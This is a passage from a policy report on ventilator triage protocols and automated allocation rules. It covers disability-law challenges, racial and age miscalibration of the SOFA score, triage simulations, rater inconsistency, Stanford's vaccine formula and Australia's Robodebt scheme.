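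Bagenstos, who represented the complainants in several of the disputes, argues in *Who Gets the Ventilator?* (2020) that protocols that expressly give disabled people lower priority violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, the Rehabilitation Act and the Affordable Care Act. Most of these laws protect only people who are "qualified" for a benefit, so a hospital might reply that a patient with a worse outlook is not qualified for a scarce ventilator. Bagenstos responds by citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), which he reads as preventing an institution from defining a benefit so that disabled people fail to qualify for it.

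He accepts that a bus company can refuse to hire a blind driver, because nobody disputes that drivers must drive safely, and that requirement has nothing to do with disability as such. Rationing is different, in his view, because people disagree about whether to maximise lives, years of life or something else. He would allow a disability to count only if it prevented the treatment from working or would kill the patient very soon anyway.

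Bagenstos also distrusts doctors' views of disabled lives. He cites a study in which 18% of emergency care providers thought they would be glad to be alive after a spinal cord injury, while 92% of people who had survived one were glad to be alive. He points out that the ventilator shortage was partly a political choice. Disabled people had little say in how many ventilators the country stockpiled, yet these protocols made them bear the burden of the shortage. He writes that even a lottery would be fairer than the protocols.

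The disability activist Ari Ne'eman had argued against such criteria in a New York Times essay that March. He favoured treating patients first come, first served, according to Persad (2020), in *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic*. New York's Task Force had ruled that method out.

Persad agrees with Bagenstos that protocols should not exclude people by diagnosis or judge their quality of life. He defends ranking patients by medical evidence about survival, even when that puts some disabled patients lower. He notes that courts have let employers turn down drivers with epilepsy or colour blindness, though these conditions only make an accident more likely. Courts have also accepted survival rates as a reason to give a scarce liver to one patient over another.

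Persad thinks the law also allows a hospital to consider how long a patient will need a ventilator. If one patient needs it for twenty days and two others need it for ten days each, treating the two in turn could save one more life. He too cites *Choate*, in which the Court allowed a state to cover the same fourteen days of hospital care for everyone, although some disabled people needed more. Two days after his essay appeared, OCR announced the Tennessee settlement, which rejected expected duration of need on the basis of disability as a criterion.

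His main ethical argument is that ranking by survival will probably save more disabled people than a lottery would. Whether it does depends on who the patients are. Suppose a hospital has 100 ventilators for 200 patients who will die without one. With a ventilator, 125 patients have an 80% chance of survival and 75 have a 20% chance. Of the 60 disabled patients, 40 have the 80% chance and 20 have the 20% chance.

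A lottery for everyone would treat half of each group and save 18 disabled patients on average, 16 with the better chance and 2 with the worse. A lottery among only the 125 patients with the better chance would save about 26 disabled patients. Total survivors would rise from about 58 to 80, but all 20 disabled patients with the worse chance would die.

If only 10 of the 60 disabled patients have the better chance, the lottery for everyone saves 9 disabled patients and ranking by survival saves about 6. Persad's prediction therefore holds only if enough disabled patients have conditions that do little to reduce their chances, such as deafness or a speech disability.

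Persad's argument also depends on an accurate score. Suppose that in the first case, 15 of the 40 disabled patients with the better chance are in C's position, so SOFA wrongly puts them in the lower group. Ranking by survival then saves about 18 disabled patients, no more than the lottery for everyone does. Someone who accepts Persad's argument therefore has a strong reason to support the SOFA adjustments that the complainants wanted.

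The remaining disagreement is narrower than the essays' titles suggest. The framework Bagenstos helped write allows some ranking by short-term survival if doctors assess each patient individually. OCR took a similar position. Persad thinks the law also permits ranking by length of life, but he prefers short-term predictions on ethical grounds because they are less uncertain and less affected by social injustice.

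Hellman and Nicholson (2021), in *Rationing and Disability*, extend the legal challenge to rules that do not mention disability. They judge triage protocols by disparate impact and propose reserving some resources to balance efficiency with equity. Their approach fits the coma score better than Bagenstos's main argument does, because his deals with explicit exclusions.

No court settled the dispute, because OCR closed the Alabama and Tennessee cases without finding liability. Persad calls it plausible but contestable that disability law governs treatment rationing at all, and some federal appeals courts have held that such law does not cover medical treatment decisions.

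### Why the faults were easy to find

The complainants found the exclusions by reading the protocols, without patient records or a technical audit. Finding the coma-score problem took some arithmetic, but Alabama had printed the SOFA table and the coma scale on consecutive pages, so a reader could work out how the scoring would affect a patient who could not speak.

They also knew whom to ask for changes, because an identifiable body was responsible for each text and could delete a sentence or add an exception without rebuilding anything. OCR could contact Alabama's health department, and the state disowned its old criteria within days. NICE corrected its guideline less than a week after publishing it.

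The American complainants relied on technology-neutral anti-discrimination laws. One of these, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, is also the basis for the federal rule on patient care decision support tools. An AI-specific law would not have helped the Tennessee complainants challenge the 2016 guidance.

The faults were easy to find, yet Alabama's criteria were ten years old when the complaint arrived, and Tennessee's guidance was nearly four. Alabama had also encouraged hospitals to build their own plans from its template, so correcting the state's text did not necessarily correct every copy. Any hospital that had used the template would have had to find and change the same passages itself.

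## Can a score that never mentions race disadvantage Black patients?

In April 2020, Massachusetts published a plan for rationing ventilators that it said took no account of race. Anand (2020), a doctor treating COVID-19 patients at a public hospital in the state, disagreed in *Algorithms of Inequality*. Anand pointed out that the plan ranked patients by the SOFA organ-failure score, which counts creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Black Americans have higher creatinine on average. Some have chronic kidney disease, but others have healthy kidneys. Anand expected the plan to give them lower priority partly for reasons unrelated to their chance of surviving COVID-19.

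Disability groups could quote Alabama's and Tennessee's protocols to prove that the states excluded certain patients. Nobody could prove Anand's claim that way, because it depended on whether Black patients survive more often than white patients with the same score.

### How creatinine adds points

Suppose patients E, F and G each have 5 SOFA points from organs other than the kidneys. E has had kidney disease for ten years, and E's creatinine is always about 3.6. F was healthy until this week, but F's kidneys are now failing and F's creatinine has risen from 0.9 to 3.6. G's kidneys are normal.

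E and F each get 3 kidney points, for a total of 8, and New York codes them yellow. G stays at 5 and is coded red. F's jump is a sign that the illness is overwhelming the body, while E's reading is not, though chronic kidney disease may carry some risk of its own. E is in much the same position as patient C, who lost priority because of a lifelong inability to speak.

New York no longer excludes dialysis patients, but those with a creatinine of 5 or more still start with 4 points. Someone with healthy kidneys and a usual creatinine of 1.3 gets one more point than someone at 1.1, which can be enough to move a patient from the red category (a score of 7) to yellow (8).

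### An inaccurate score or a sicker group

Suppose 20% of white patients with a score of 8 die, but only 12% of Black patients with that score do. The score then overpredicts death for Black patients, and a hospital that uses it will rank some Black patients below white patients who are less likely to survive. Statisticians call this poor calibration, meaning that the risk a score predicts for a group doesn't match the group's actual death rate.

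Now suppose 20% of patients with a score of 8 die in both groups, but Black patients are twice as likely to arrive with an 8. The score is accurate, but Black patients still get fewer ventilators because they arrive sicker. They may have had less preventive care, or they may have put off coming in because they distrusted the health system.

Changing the kidney points could correct the inaccurate score, but it would not help a group that arrives sicker. The University of Pittsburgh's 2021 policy, which raises the priority of patients from deprived neighbourhoods, is meant to help such groups. To tell the two problems apart, researchers need to know which patients died, not just how many Black and white patients fall in each priority band.

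### What hospital records show

Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) tested the SOFA score's calibration by race in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*. They compared scores with deaths in hospital across 111,885 intensive care admissions of Black and white patients at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The median score was 4 in both groups, and New York's protocol would have put 82.5% of Black patients and 83.0% of white patients in the red band. But 4.0% of the Black patients in that band died, compared with 5.1% of the white patients.

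The kidney points explain part of this. Among patients with equal kidney points, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death. The blood-clotting points erred in the opposite direction, with 9% higher odds for Black patients, and the points for the other four organs showed no clear difference. The overall gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, and they could not identify its cause.

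To estimate the harm, they raised the cut-offs for Black patients until Black and white patients who qualified for a ventilator had equal odds of dying, which took two points. By that measure, if only red patients got ventilators, New York's protocol would wrongly refuse them in 1,501 admissions of Black patients, or 9.0%. Pittsburgh's SOFA bands, which have a narrower top band, would do so in 2,601, or 15.6%.

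These estimates may be too high, because they depend on the average death rate of everyone who qualifies. In the raw data, Black patients had clearly better survival at scores of 0 to 3 and at 5, which already put them in the top priority band. Among patients with scores of 8 to 11, who would miss out on treatment in a severe shortage, 22.2% of Black and 21.1% of white patients died, a difference that could be due to chance. But the error also affected sicker patients. Within the same hospital, Black patients in the lowest priority band had 21% lower odds of dying than white patients in that band.

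*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021) reports a similar pattern for SOFA and two other intensive care scores. All three overpredicted death, most notably for African American and Hispanic patients, but they ranked patients by risk about equally well within each group. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the study and Miller's share a database.

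None of Miller's patients had COVID-19. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,320 patients admitted to Yale's five-hospital system between March and August 2020. About 20% of Black patients scored 6 or more on the first day, compared with 14% of white and 11% of Hispanic patients. Under Pittsburgh's protocol, a score of 6 is enough to worsen a patient's priority score by a point. The gap between Black and white patients persisted after adjustment for age, sex, weight, insurance and chronic illness.

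The researchers did not compare the scores with deaths, so they could not tell whether Black patients' scores were inflated or Black patients were sicker. Patients on Medicaid and patients without insurance showed no similar rise in scores, so the researchers tentatively suggested that discrimination had led Black patients to come to hospital later.

*The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) did look at deaths. It covered 2,554 patients from the same hospitals and nearly the same months, so the two studies share many patients. Black patients had higher scores than white patients but died less often (11.0% compared with 14.5%). Roy and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use SOFA to determine access to care.

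The Yale data suggest a narrower conclusion, that the main fault may be that SOFA ignores age. The median age was 62 for Black patients and 75 for white patients, and older patients were much more likely to die. After adjustment for age, SOFA score and other factors, the odds of death were about the same for both groups (1.09 times as high for Black patients, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.54). Among patients with scores of 6 or more, whom a protocol would have moved down the list, Black and white patients had similar odds of dying even before adjustment. The intervals are wide enough that the kidney points could also be wrong.

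### Adding age to the score

Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested what happens when age is added. Persad, the law professor who defended ranking patients by survival, is a co-author. They studied 7,660 adults who needed life support (a ventilator, drugs to hold up blood pressure, or high levels of oxygen) at 22 Midwestern hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022. Some patients needed it more than once, giving 16,711 episodes in all. The researchers sampled the patients so that 90% had tested positive for COVID-19, to imitate a severe surge. They counted an episode as a death if it ended with the patient dying in intensive care or moving to hospice care.

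They built their formula on 12 hospitals in the Chicago area and tested it on 10 in and around St. Louis. In the Chicago data, each extra decade of age multiplied the odds of death by 1.36 when SOFA stayed the same. One extra SOFA point had a much smaller effect, raising the odds by about an eighth, so a decade was worth 2.6 points and a year was worth 0.26. Counting from age 18 gives the new score:

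0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

The researchers measured how well each score ranked patients using the AUC, which is the chance that a score rates a randomly chosen patient who died as being at greater risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random ranking would get 0.5. In St. Louis, SOFA alone got 0.54 and New York's three colour bands got 0.51, so the bands did almost no better than a lottery. SOFA plus age got 0.62, which still puts nearly four pairs in ten in the wrong order. (The paper's abstract gives 0.66, which is the Chicago figure.)

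The errors by age were large. In St. Louis, SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. For patients over 80 it predicted 14%, and 31% died. SOFA plus age came much closer to the actual rate in nearly every age group. The errors by race were smaller, and adding age only partly corrected them:

| Patients | Actual deaths | Predicted by SOFA alone | Predicted by SOFA plus age |
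|---|---|---|---|
| Black, Chicago area | 20.5% | 23.6% | 22.7% |
| White, Chicago area | 25.9% | 22.9% | 24.6% |
| Hispanic, Chicago area | 20.8% | 22.3% | 19.9% |
| Black, St. Louis area | 12.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| White, St. Louis area | 14.5% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Hispanic, St. Louis area | 8.9% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

For Black patients, adding age cut the overprediction from 3.1 to 2.2 percentage points in Chicago and from 1.6 to 1.4 in St. Louis. Most of the error remained, which fits Miller's finding better than Yale's. The St. Louis figures for Hispanic patients come from only 58 people. For patients the hospitals recorded as another race, adding age made the St. Louis prediction worse.

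Hermsen and colleagues attribute the remaining error for Black patients partly to creatinine. Adding race to the formula might cancel out the error, but they reject this because it would explicitly rank one patient above another by race. They want the organ-failure score itself corrected.

The study has other limits. The three hospital networks recorded data differently, and St. Louis patients had the maximum brain score more often, which may be why SOFA predicted so much worse there. None of the hospitals ran out of ventilators, so everyone in the data received treatment.

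### Patients A and B again

New York's protocol gave the last ventilator to patient B, aged 82, instead of patient A, aged 35. With Hermsen's formula their scores are:

- A: 0.26 × (35 − 18) + 8 = 12.4
- B: 0.26 × (82 − 18) + 6 = 22.6

The patient with the lower score has priority, so A gets the ventilator. The formula implies that B's odds of dying are more than three times A's. A also has priority under Pittsburgh's protocol, but because B has heart disease, which the formula does not include.

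Age dominates this comparison. B would still rank behind A with a SOFA score of 0, and A would keep priority even with a score of 18, which would mean most of A's organs were failing. The formula is a straight line fitted to patients who mostly scored 7 or less, so it is unreliable at such extremes. The weight on age also depends on how poorly SOFA predicted survival in these hospitals. Where each SOFA point predicts a larger change in survival, a decade of age is worth fewer points.

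Many states removed age from their plans or gave it less weight after the Office for Civil Rights objected to age cut-offs. Hermsen and colleagues reply that federal age-discrimination rules let age stand in for a characteristic that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance of surviving. They also argue that leaving age out is unfair to younger patients, whose risk SOFA overstates. Their formula has no age cut-off, but an 82-year-old would almost always lose to a 35-year-old.

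### Simulated shortages

A score's accuracy in ordinary records does not show who would lose a ventilator in a shortage, so researchers have also simulated shortages using data from real patients. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replayed the spring 2020 surge at one New York City hospital system as though it had followed the state's protocol. In the simulation, rationing began on March 31, once patients were using 95% of the 263 ventilators the system had owned before the pandemic, and lasted 15 days. All 674 patients in that period had actually received a ventilator, so the researchers knew who survived with one. They ran the simulation 10,000 times because the protocol uses lotteries, whose results vary.

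In this replay, an average of 164 patients lost a ventilator or never got one. In reality, 44.4% of them had survived, compared with 34.8% of the patients who received the freed ventilators. The protocol moved ventilators towards people who were less likely to live, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = .06).

About 94% of these losses came when doctors reassessed patients already on ventilators. Under New York's rules, a patient whose score stops improving moves to blue. Almost half of the patients who lost out had been on a ventilator for at least a week, with a score that was moderate, or low but not falling. About 61% of them had survived. Walsh and colleagues tried taking ventilators first from the blue patients with the highest current scores. With that change, only 25.3% of the patients who lost out would have survived, but about 24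 more patients lost out.

Black patients were 12.2% of the group and 11.6% of those who lost out, so the protocol did not appear to widen racial gaps. This evidence is weak because there were only 82 Black patients and the hospitals had no recorded race for almost a third of the group. Similar shares also do not show that the score was accurate for both groups, as Miller's data showed.

Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, compared a lottery with five ways of ranking patients, using 3,707 ventilator admissions at a hospital system in Rochester, New York. About a third were COVID-19 cases. Three of the rankings were protocols from New York, Maryland and Colorado, one used exact SOFA score, and one used ten-year age bands. The simulation paired patients at random and gave each pair's one ventilator to the patient the protocol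 ranked higher. The table shows how many more lives each protocol saved than a lottery, per 1,000 patients in each group.

| Protocol | All patients | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado (SOFA, illnesses and age) | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Exact SOFA score | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York (SOFA bands) | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
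| Maryland (SOFA bands and illnesses) | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

Ranking by age saved the most lives and the most life-years, about 3,400 life-years per 1,000 patients compared with about 400 for New York's protocol. The New York and Pittsburgh protocols had differed on whether to maximise lives or life-years, but in Rochester the same protocols did well on both. The advantage of ranking by age depended on the size of the shortage. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, it saved only about 5 more lives per 1,000 than a lottery.

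Black and Hispanic patients gained most from ranking by age because they were younger, averaging 56 and 53 years old compared with 64 for white patients. They also did slightly better than white patients when the simulation used SOFA alone, the opposite of what the Yale studies would predict. In Rochester, white patients had the higher average score, 3.7 compared with 3.5 for Black patients. Herington and colleagues suspect that this reflects who comes to their hospitals, since poorer, sicker Black and Hispanic patients may have gone to the area's other large hospital system.

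They describe New York's protocol as a case of "levelling down", in which equality between groups comes from making some worse off without making anyone much better off. This fits the comparison with exact SOFA scores, which would save 25 more Black patients and 34 more Hispanic patients per 1,000 in each group than New York's bands, and about one fewer white patient per 1,000. It fits the comparison with age bands less well, because they would save about nine fewer white patients per 1,000. That is a trade-off between groups, even if age bands save more lives in total.

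Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Simulating crisis triage* that a realistic simulation needs patients who arrive day by day in an actual surge, ventilators that become free as others recover or die, and repeated reassessment. They criticise simulations that draw small groups of patients at random and assume they all arrived at once during an arbitrary shortage. The Rochester simulation does this. It also leaves out reassessment, which caused nearly all the losses in the New York City replay, so its table is a guide only to first decisions.

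By these standards, the 2023 replay is the better test of New York's protocol as a whole, though the same researchers wrote the standards. Its realistic timing also does not make up for having only 82 Black patients. Both simulations assume that everyone who loses out on a ventilator dies, and they treat missing test results as normal, which can make very sick patients look well. The 2026 paper describes a larger simulation, with 2,365 patients and eight ways of allocating ventilators, but leaves the results on survival and race for a later publication.

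### Should hospitals abandon the scores?

Annas and Crosby, in *Standard Racism*, want hospitals to stop using both SOFA scores and triage teams. They expect shortages to fall mainly on hospitals that serve poor and minority communities, so any lower standard of care would mainly apply there too. They cite a federal preparedness office's view that using SOFA to make treatment decisions "is not ethically justified". They think doctors should decide on treatment with each patient and family, and nobody should remove a ventilator against a patient's will. They do not explain how a doctor should choose between two patients who both want the last ventilator.

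Defenders of scores reply that unaided judgement can be biased too. Tolchin and colleagues, who found the racial gap at Yale, still expect allocation without a standard protocol to be highly variable and inequitable. Walsh and colleagues argue that a score promotes consistency and lets the public hold a hospital accountable. New York's Task Force had already rejected first come, first served, which needs no score, because it would disadvantage poorer patients. The survey that Bagenstos cited on emergency care providers' views of spinal cord injury is another reason to doubt that doctors would do better without rules. But none of these studies measured the decisions of doctors who had no protocol, so they don't test whether a flawed score is better than unaided judgement.

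Hospitals could also keep a score and repair it. Colorado addressed inaccuracy in 2021 by switching to a modified SOFA meant to reduce the effect of creatinine. Tolchin and colleagues suggest a small bonus for patients from deprived areas, and Miller and colleagues describe reserving some ventilators for disadvantaged groups. Those two measures would help patients who arrive sicker, even if the score is accurate.

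### Why reading the protocol was not enough

Anand identified creatinine as a problem by reading the Massachusetts plan. But the text could not show whether Black patients survived more often than other patients with the same score, by how much, or whether another part of the score offset the difference, as the clotting points partly did. A complainant would have to establish that such an effect exists before arguing that it is unlawful.

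Tennessee's rule excluded people with advanced neuromuscular disease in every hospital that followed it, but the effect of the creatinine points depends on the patients. Black patients had higher scores than white patients at Yale, lower scores in Rochester and nearly the same scores in Miller's national data. Detecting the error requires records of who died, each patient's race, and enough patients to distinguish a gap of one or two percentage points from chance. Miller and colleagues used records from 2014 and 2015 for their test, which they published in 2021, six years after New York published its guidelines.

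The updated score, SOFA-2, had the same gap in testing. Ranzani and colleagues published it in October 2025 after validating it on more than 3 million intensive care admissions, but they did not check its accuracy by age, sex or race. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did, using 64,015 patients at a Boston hospital. The new score had an AUC of 0.85 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 0.72 for those aged 75 and over. It still overpredicted death in the young and underpredicted it in the old.

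Ellen and colleagues found no significant difference in ranking accuracy between recorded racial groups, and similar calibration. But the hospital had no recorded race for 14.3% of patients, and those patients died at nearly twice the overall rate.

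## Does it matter whether a person or a computer applies the rule?

SOFA's errors for Black patients and older patients come from the rule, so they would be just as large whether a nurse or software added up the points. Who applies the rule can still matter, because people misread or bend rules in different ways. A computer applies the same rule to every case, including cases nobody considered when writing it.

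### SOFA by hand and by computer

In *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues (2026) compared specialist doctors with a program they wrote to calculate SOFA from the electronic records of intensive care patients in Stockholm. Two doctors separately scored 300 randomly chosen patient-days, and a third settled any differences. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the program and the doctors reached 0.99, and the two doctors reached 0.98 with each other.

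Both the doctors and the program had help. The doctors practised together on ten cases first and had no patients waiting. Earlier studies found that scores differed substantially between doctors, especially for the brain, circulation and lungs, and more so among less experienced staff. The program needed a separate machine-learning tool to remove venous blood samples that staff had mislabelled as arterial, since these would have made patients' lungs look worse than they were. Another tool removed false blood pressure readings. Even so, only 250 of the 300 days had a complete score because of missing data.

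So patient A should score 8 whether a person or a computer applies the rule, provided the staff are experienced and the records are clean, but hospitals in a surge may have neither.

### Protocols that call for judgement

SOFA scores are based mostly on laboratory numbers. Many triage protocols also require a forecast, and people agree much less about those. *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* (Abma, Olthuis and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 study in which eight triage teams from four Dutch hospitals received the national guidelines and files on fictional patients. The guidelines call for excluding some patients on medical grounds, then comparing frailty and chance of survival, then favouring certain infected health workers and younger age groups, and finally drawing lots. Dutch hospitals would have been legally required to follow these steps if the government had declared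 a national shortage.

Four of the teams ranked one set of eight patients, and all four gave the first bed to the same 17-year-old and the second to the same 31-year-old. The other four teams ranked a different set, and two patients in it fared very differently from hospital to hospital:

| Patient | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 22, eighth suicide attempt | First | Sixth | First | Not admitted |
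| Man, 40, Down syndrome, otherwise healthy | Third | Third | Not admitted | Fourth |

Some differences were innocent, because only one hospital could give a certain breathing treatment outside intensive care. Abma and colleagues thought the rankings were similar overall, though teams often reached them for different reasons. But some teams added considerations of their own, partly to avoid ranking patients by age group, which the guidelines required. Many team members did not know the guidelines in detail, despite training.

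Agreement was worse in Germany. Bushuven, Bentele and colleagues (2023), in *Single-rater reliability of a three-dimensional instrument for decision-making in tertiary triage*, asked intensive care doctors to rate sixteen written cases on the patient's chance of survival, chance of recovering the ability to make decisions, and likely length of stay. Each rating earned 0, 5, 20 or 30 points, so doctors one step apart could differ by 15. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the doctors reached 0.25 on survival and 0.13 on total points. Three cases appeared twice, and the doctors matched their own earlier survival ratings only moderately well (0.50 to 0.57). Only 29 of the 80 doctors invited finished the survey, so the figures are rough.

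One of the German cases involved a pharmacist with ALS who wanted a breathing tube so that he could finish his writing with an eye-controlled computer. Some doctors gave him a poor rating for the ability to make his own decisions, which he plainly had. The printed instrument did not call for that rating.

Doctors can also bend a protocol in the patient's favour. Butler, Webster and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations*, studied 41 people who took part in practice triage sessions in Washington State. One critical care doctor said they leaned towards the higher category when unsure: "I'd rather overestimate someone's chance of survival than underestimate." This is humane, but if every doubtful patient moves up, the top group grows and more decisions depend on the tie-breaking rule.

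Even a protocol made of yes-or-no questions leaves room for inconsistency. START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which rescuers use after disasters, has five steps:

1. Anyone who can walk is green, for minor injuries.
2. Anyone who is not breathing is red if breathing starts when a rescuer opens the airway, and black, for dead or beyond help, if it does not.
3. Anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute is red, for immediate treatment.
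4. Anyone with no pulse at the wrist, or whose skin takes more than two seconds to regain its colour after pressure, is red.
5. Anyone who cannot follow a simple command is red. Everyone left is yellow and can wait.

HMP Global Learning Network's *Triage is Broken* describes a disaster exercise in which correct use of the START triage protocol would have produced no green tags, yet teams assigned from 0 to 29. One team's first choice for transport was another team's last. *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals* reports that staff at Heidelberg University Hospital did better in an exercise with a different, two-stage process, putting 75.4% of 91 simulated casualties in the right category.

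All of this evidence comes from exercises in which no lives were at stake. Still, under the same written rule, a patient could plausibly get a ventilator at one hospital and not at another, a harm that a shared program would avoid.

### Turning a rule into code

A program applies a rule consistently only because somebody has already settled every question that the written rule left open. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers therefore change a policy when they translate it into code. In effect they make new policy, without the authority to do so and without the public notice and comment that American agencies normally owe. One of her main examples was Colorado's benefits system, in which programmers had coded hundreds of rules incorrectly. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites an experiment showing that even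 a speed limit is harder to code than it looks.

Ventilator protocols have the same problem. Walsh and colleagues had to turn several written protocols into code for their larger simulation. One from Pennsylvania adds four points, which lowers priority, for severe heart failure "plus evidence of frailty", and it uses the same wording for severe lung disease. The researchers coded frailty as 6 or more on the Clinical Frailty Scale for heart patients but 5 or more for lung patients, so a patient with a score of 5 would get the four points for severe lung disease but not for severe heart failure. They could not code New York's catch-all exclusion for other quickly fatal conditions, so the simulated New York protocol turns away fewer people at the start than the real one might.

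A triage officer with a printed card also has to decide what counts as frail, and different officers might use different, unstated thresholds. Coding the rule replaces these with a single threshold, which others can read and criticise if the programmers publish it, as Walsh and colleagues did. Citron's objection is strongest when the threshold is hidden in a system that no accountable official has approved.

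Code also needs an instruction for missing data. Walsh and colleagues treated a missing test result as normal, as they had in their earlier simulation, so a blank improved the patient's priority. They say this assumption matches what happens in practice. At Stanford, a blank lowered a person's priority.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a California hospital system, used a formula to decide which staff would get 5,000 first doses of COVID-19 vaccine. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that only seven went to Stanford's more than 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who treated many of the COVID-19 patients. Senior faculty who had worked from home since March were on the list.

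People wrote the formula, and it involved no machine learning, as PBS explained. In this report's terms it was an automated formula. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 91* describes points for age, job and state health guidance, up to a total of 3.48. Residents rotate between departments, so they had no assigned location to enter and got zero points for it, according to an email reported by Palo Alto Online (2020). They also got fewer points because they were young.

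An example with invented weights shows how this reverses the order. Suppose staff get 0.01 points for each year of age and up to 1 point for the risk of infection where they work, and everyone gets the same points for state guidance.

| | Age points | Location points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 68, working from home | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| Resident, 29, in the emergency department | 0.29 | 0 (blank) | 0.29 |
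| The same resident with a location entered | 0.29 | 0.90 | 1.19 |

The resident misses out on the dose because of the blank. Even with the blank filled, the resident leads by only 0.11, because the age points nearly cancel out the exposure points. Age is a sensible guide to who in the general public is likely to die of COVID-19, but the epidemiologist Whitney Robinson, quoted in Government Technology, pointed out that it gives absurd results when a hospital is choosing staff for their exposure.

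The residents found the fault by looking at who was on the list and who was not, since they knew which colleagues had been at home. The hospital's vaccine task force reportedly did not change the list when residents first complained. On December 18 more than a hundred protested, and the hospital apologised. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) quotes a director telling the crowd that "our algorithm" clearly hadn't worked. By December 24 Stanford had a new method that gave more weight to exposure in clinical work, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020).

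A few clerks scoring the staff with printed cards could have produced the same list, perhaps in a week or so. A clerk told to enter 0 for a blank would have done so. But that clerk would have seen the same blank more than a thousand times, always for a resident, and might well have asked somebody about it.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by a financial regulator. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office knew only their income over a longer period, often a whole year. The scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income.

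Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) Patient A, long since recovered, works for 13 fortnights at A$1,600 each and claims nothing. A then loses the job, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. A is entitled to every dollar. Averaging gives a different answer:

- Income for the year is 13 × 1,600 = A$20,800.
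- The average is 20,800 ÷ 26 = A$800 a fortnight.
- The benefit due on A$800 is 500 − 0.5 × (800 − 100) = A$150.
- The supposed overpayment is 500 − 150 = A$350 a fortnight, or A$4,550 over 13 fortnights.

A owes nothing but gets a bill for A$4,550. The calculation is right only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have irregular earnings. To disprove the debt, A would need payslips that might be six years old.

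The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government wrongly collected more than A$750 million of it from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023).

The fault took far longer to fix than Stanford's. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recorded that the scheme was drawing heavy criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled against the method that year. A class action followed, and the government settled it in 2020 and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

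Stanford's residents could compare their situations at work, but a person who received a Robodebt letter saw only their own and may have assumed that the government's calculation was right.

The averaging itself needed no computer. If an officer with a calculator took an hour over each case, 400,000 cases would occupy about 220 full-time staff for a year, which is expensive but possible for a national government. If the officer instead spent a day on each case getting payslips from employers, the job would need nearly 1,800 people for a year. On these rough figures, the big saving came from skipping the checks, which the computer made easy. The debts were unlawful because of the method, so a handwritten bill for A$4,550 would have been just as wrong. By the test from the start of this report, Robodebt was a difference in amount, though a very large one. An officer who had to write to A personally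 might have noticed thirteen honest reports of no income.

### Does it help to add a person?

The usual legal response to cases like these is to require a human somewhere in the process. More than forty American government policies require human oversight of algorithms or involvement in their decisions, according to a count that Crootof and colleagues cite. They think legislators often do this badly by falling into what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator sees that an algorithm does something badly and that people do it well, and so adds a person. But the person may lack the time, information or authority to correct anything, and the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone.

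People were involved in both the Stanford and Robodebt cases. At Stanford, the task force reportedly heard the complaint and kept the list. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases. They could cancel a debt but not change the formula, and the scheme continued.

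Paper procedures have the same problem. If patient C, who cannot speak, appealed an initial refusal in Pittsburgh, the team would only recalculate the score under the same rule and get the same coma score of 11.

Crootof and colleagues want laws to specify what the person is there to do, which might be to catch errors, give reasons, treat people with dignity, take responsibility or slow things down. Each job needs different training and powers. They recommend regulating the person and the machine together as one system, as the law already does with railways and nuclear reactors. They take no side on whether a person or an algorithm should decide.

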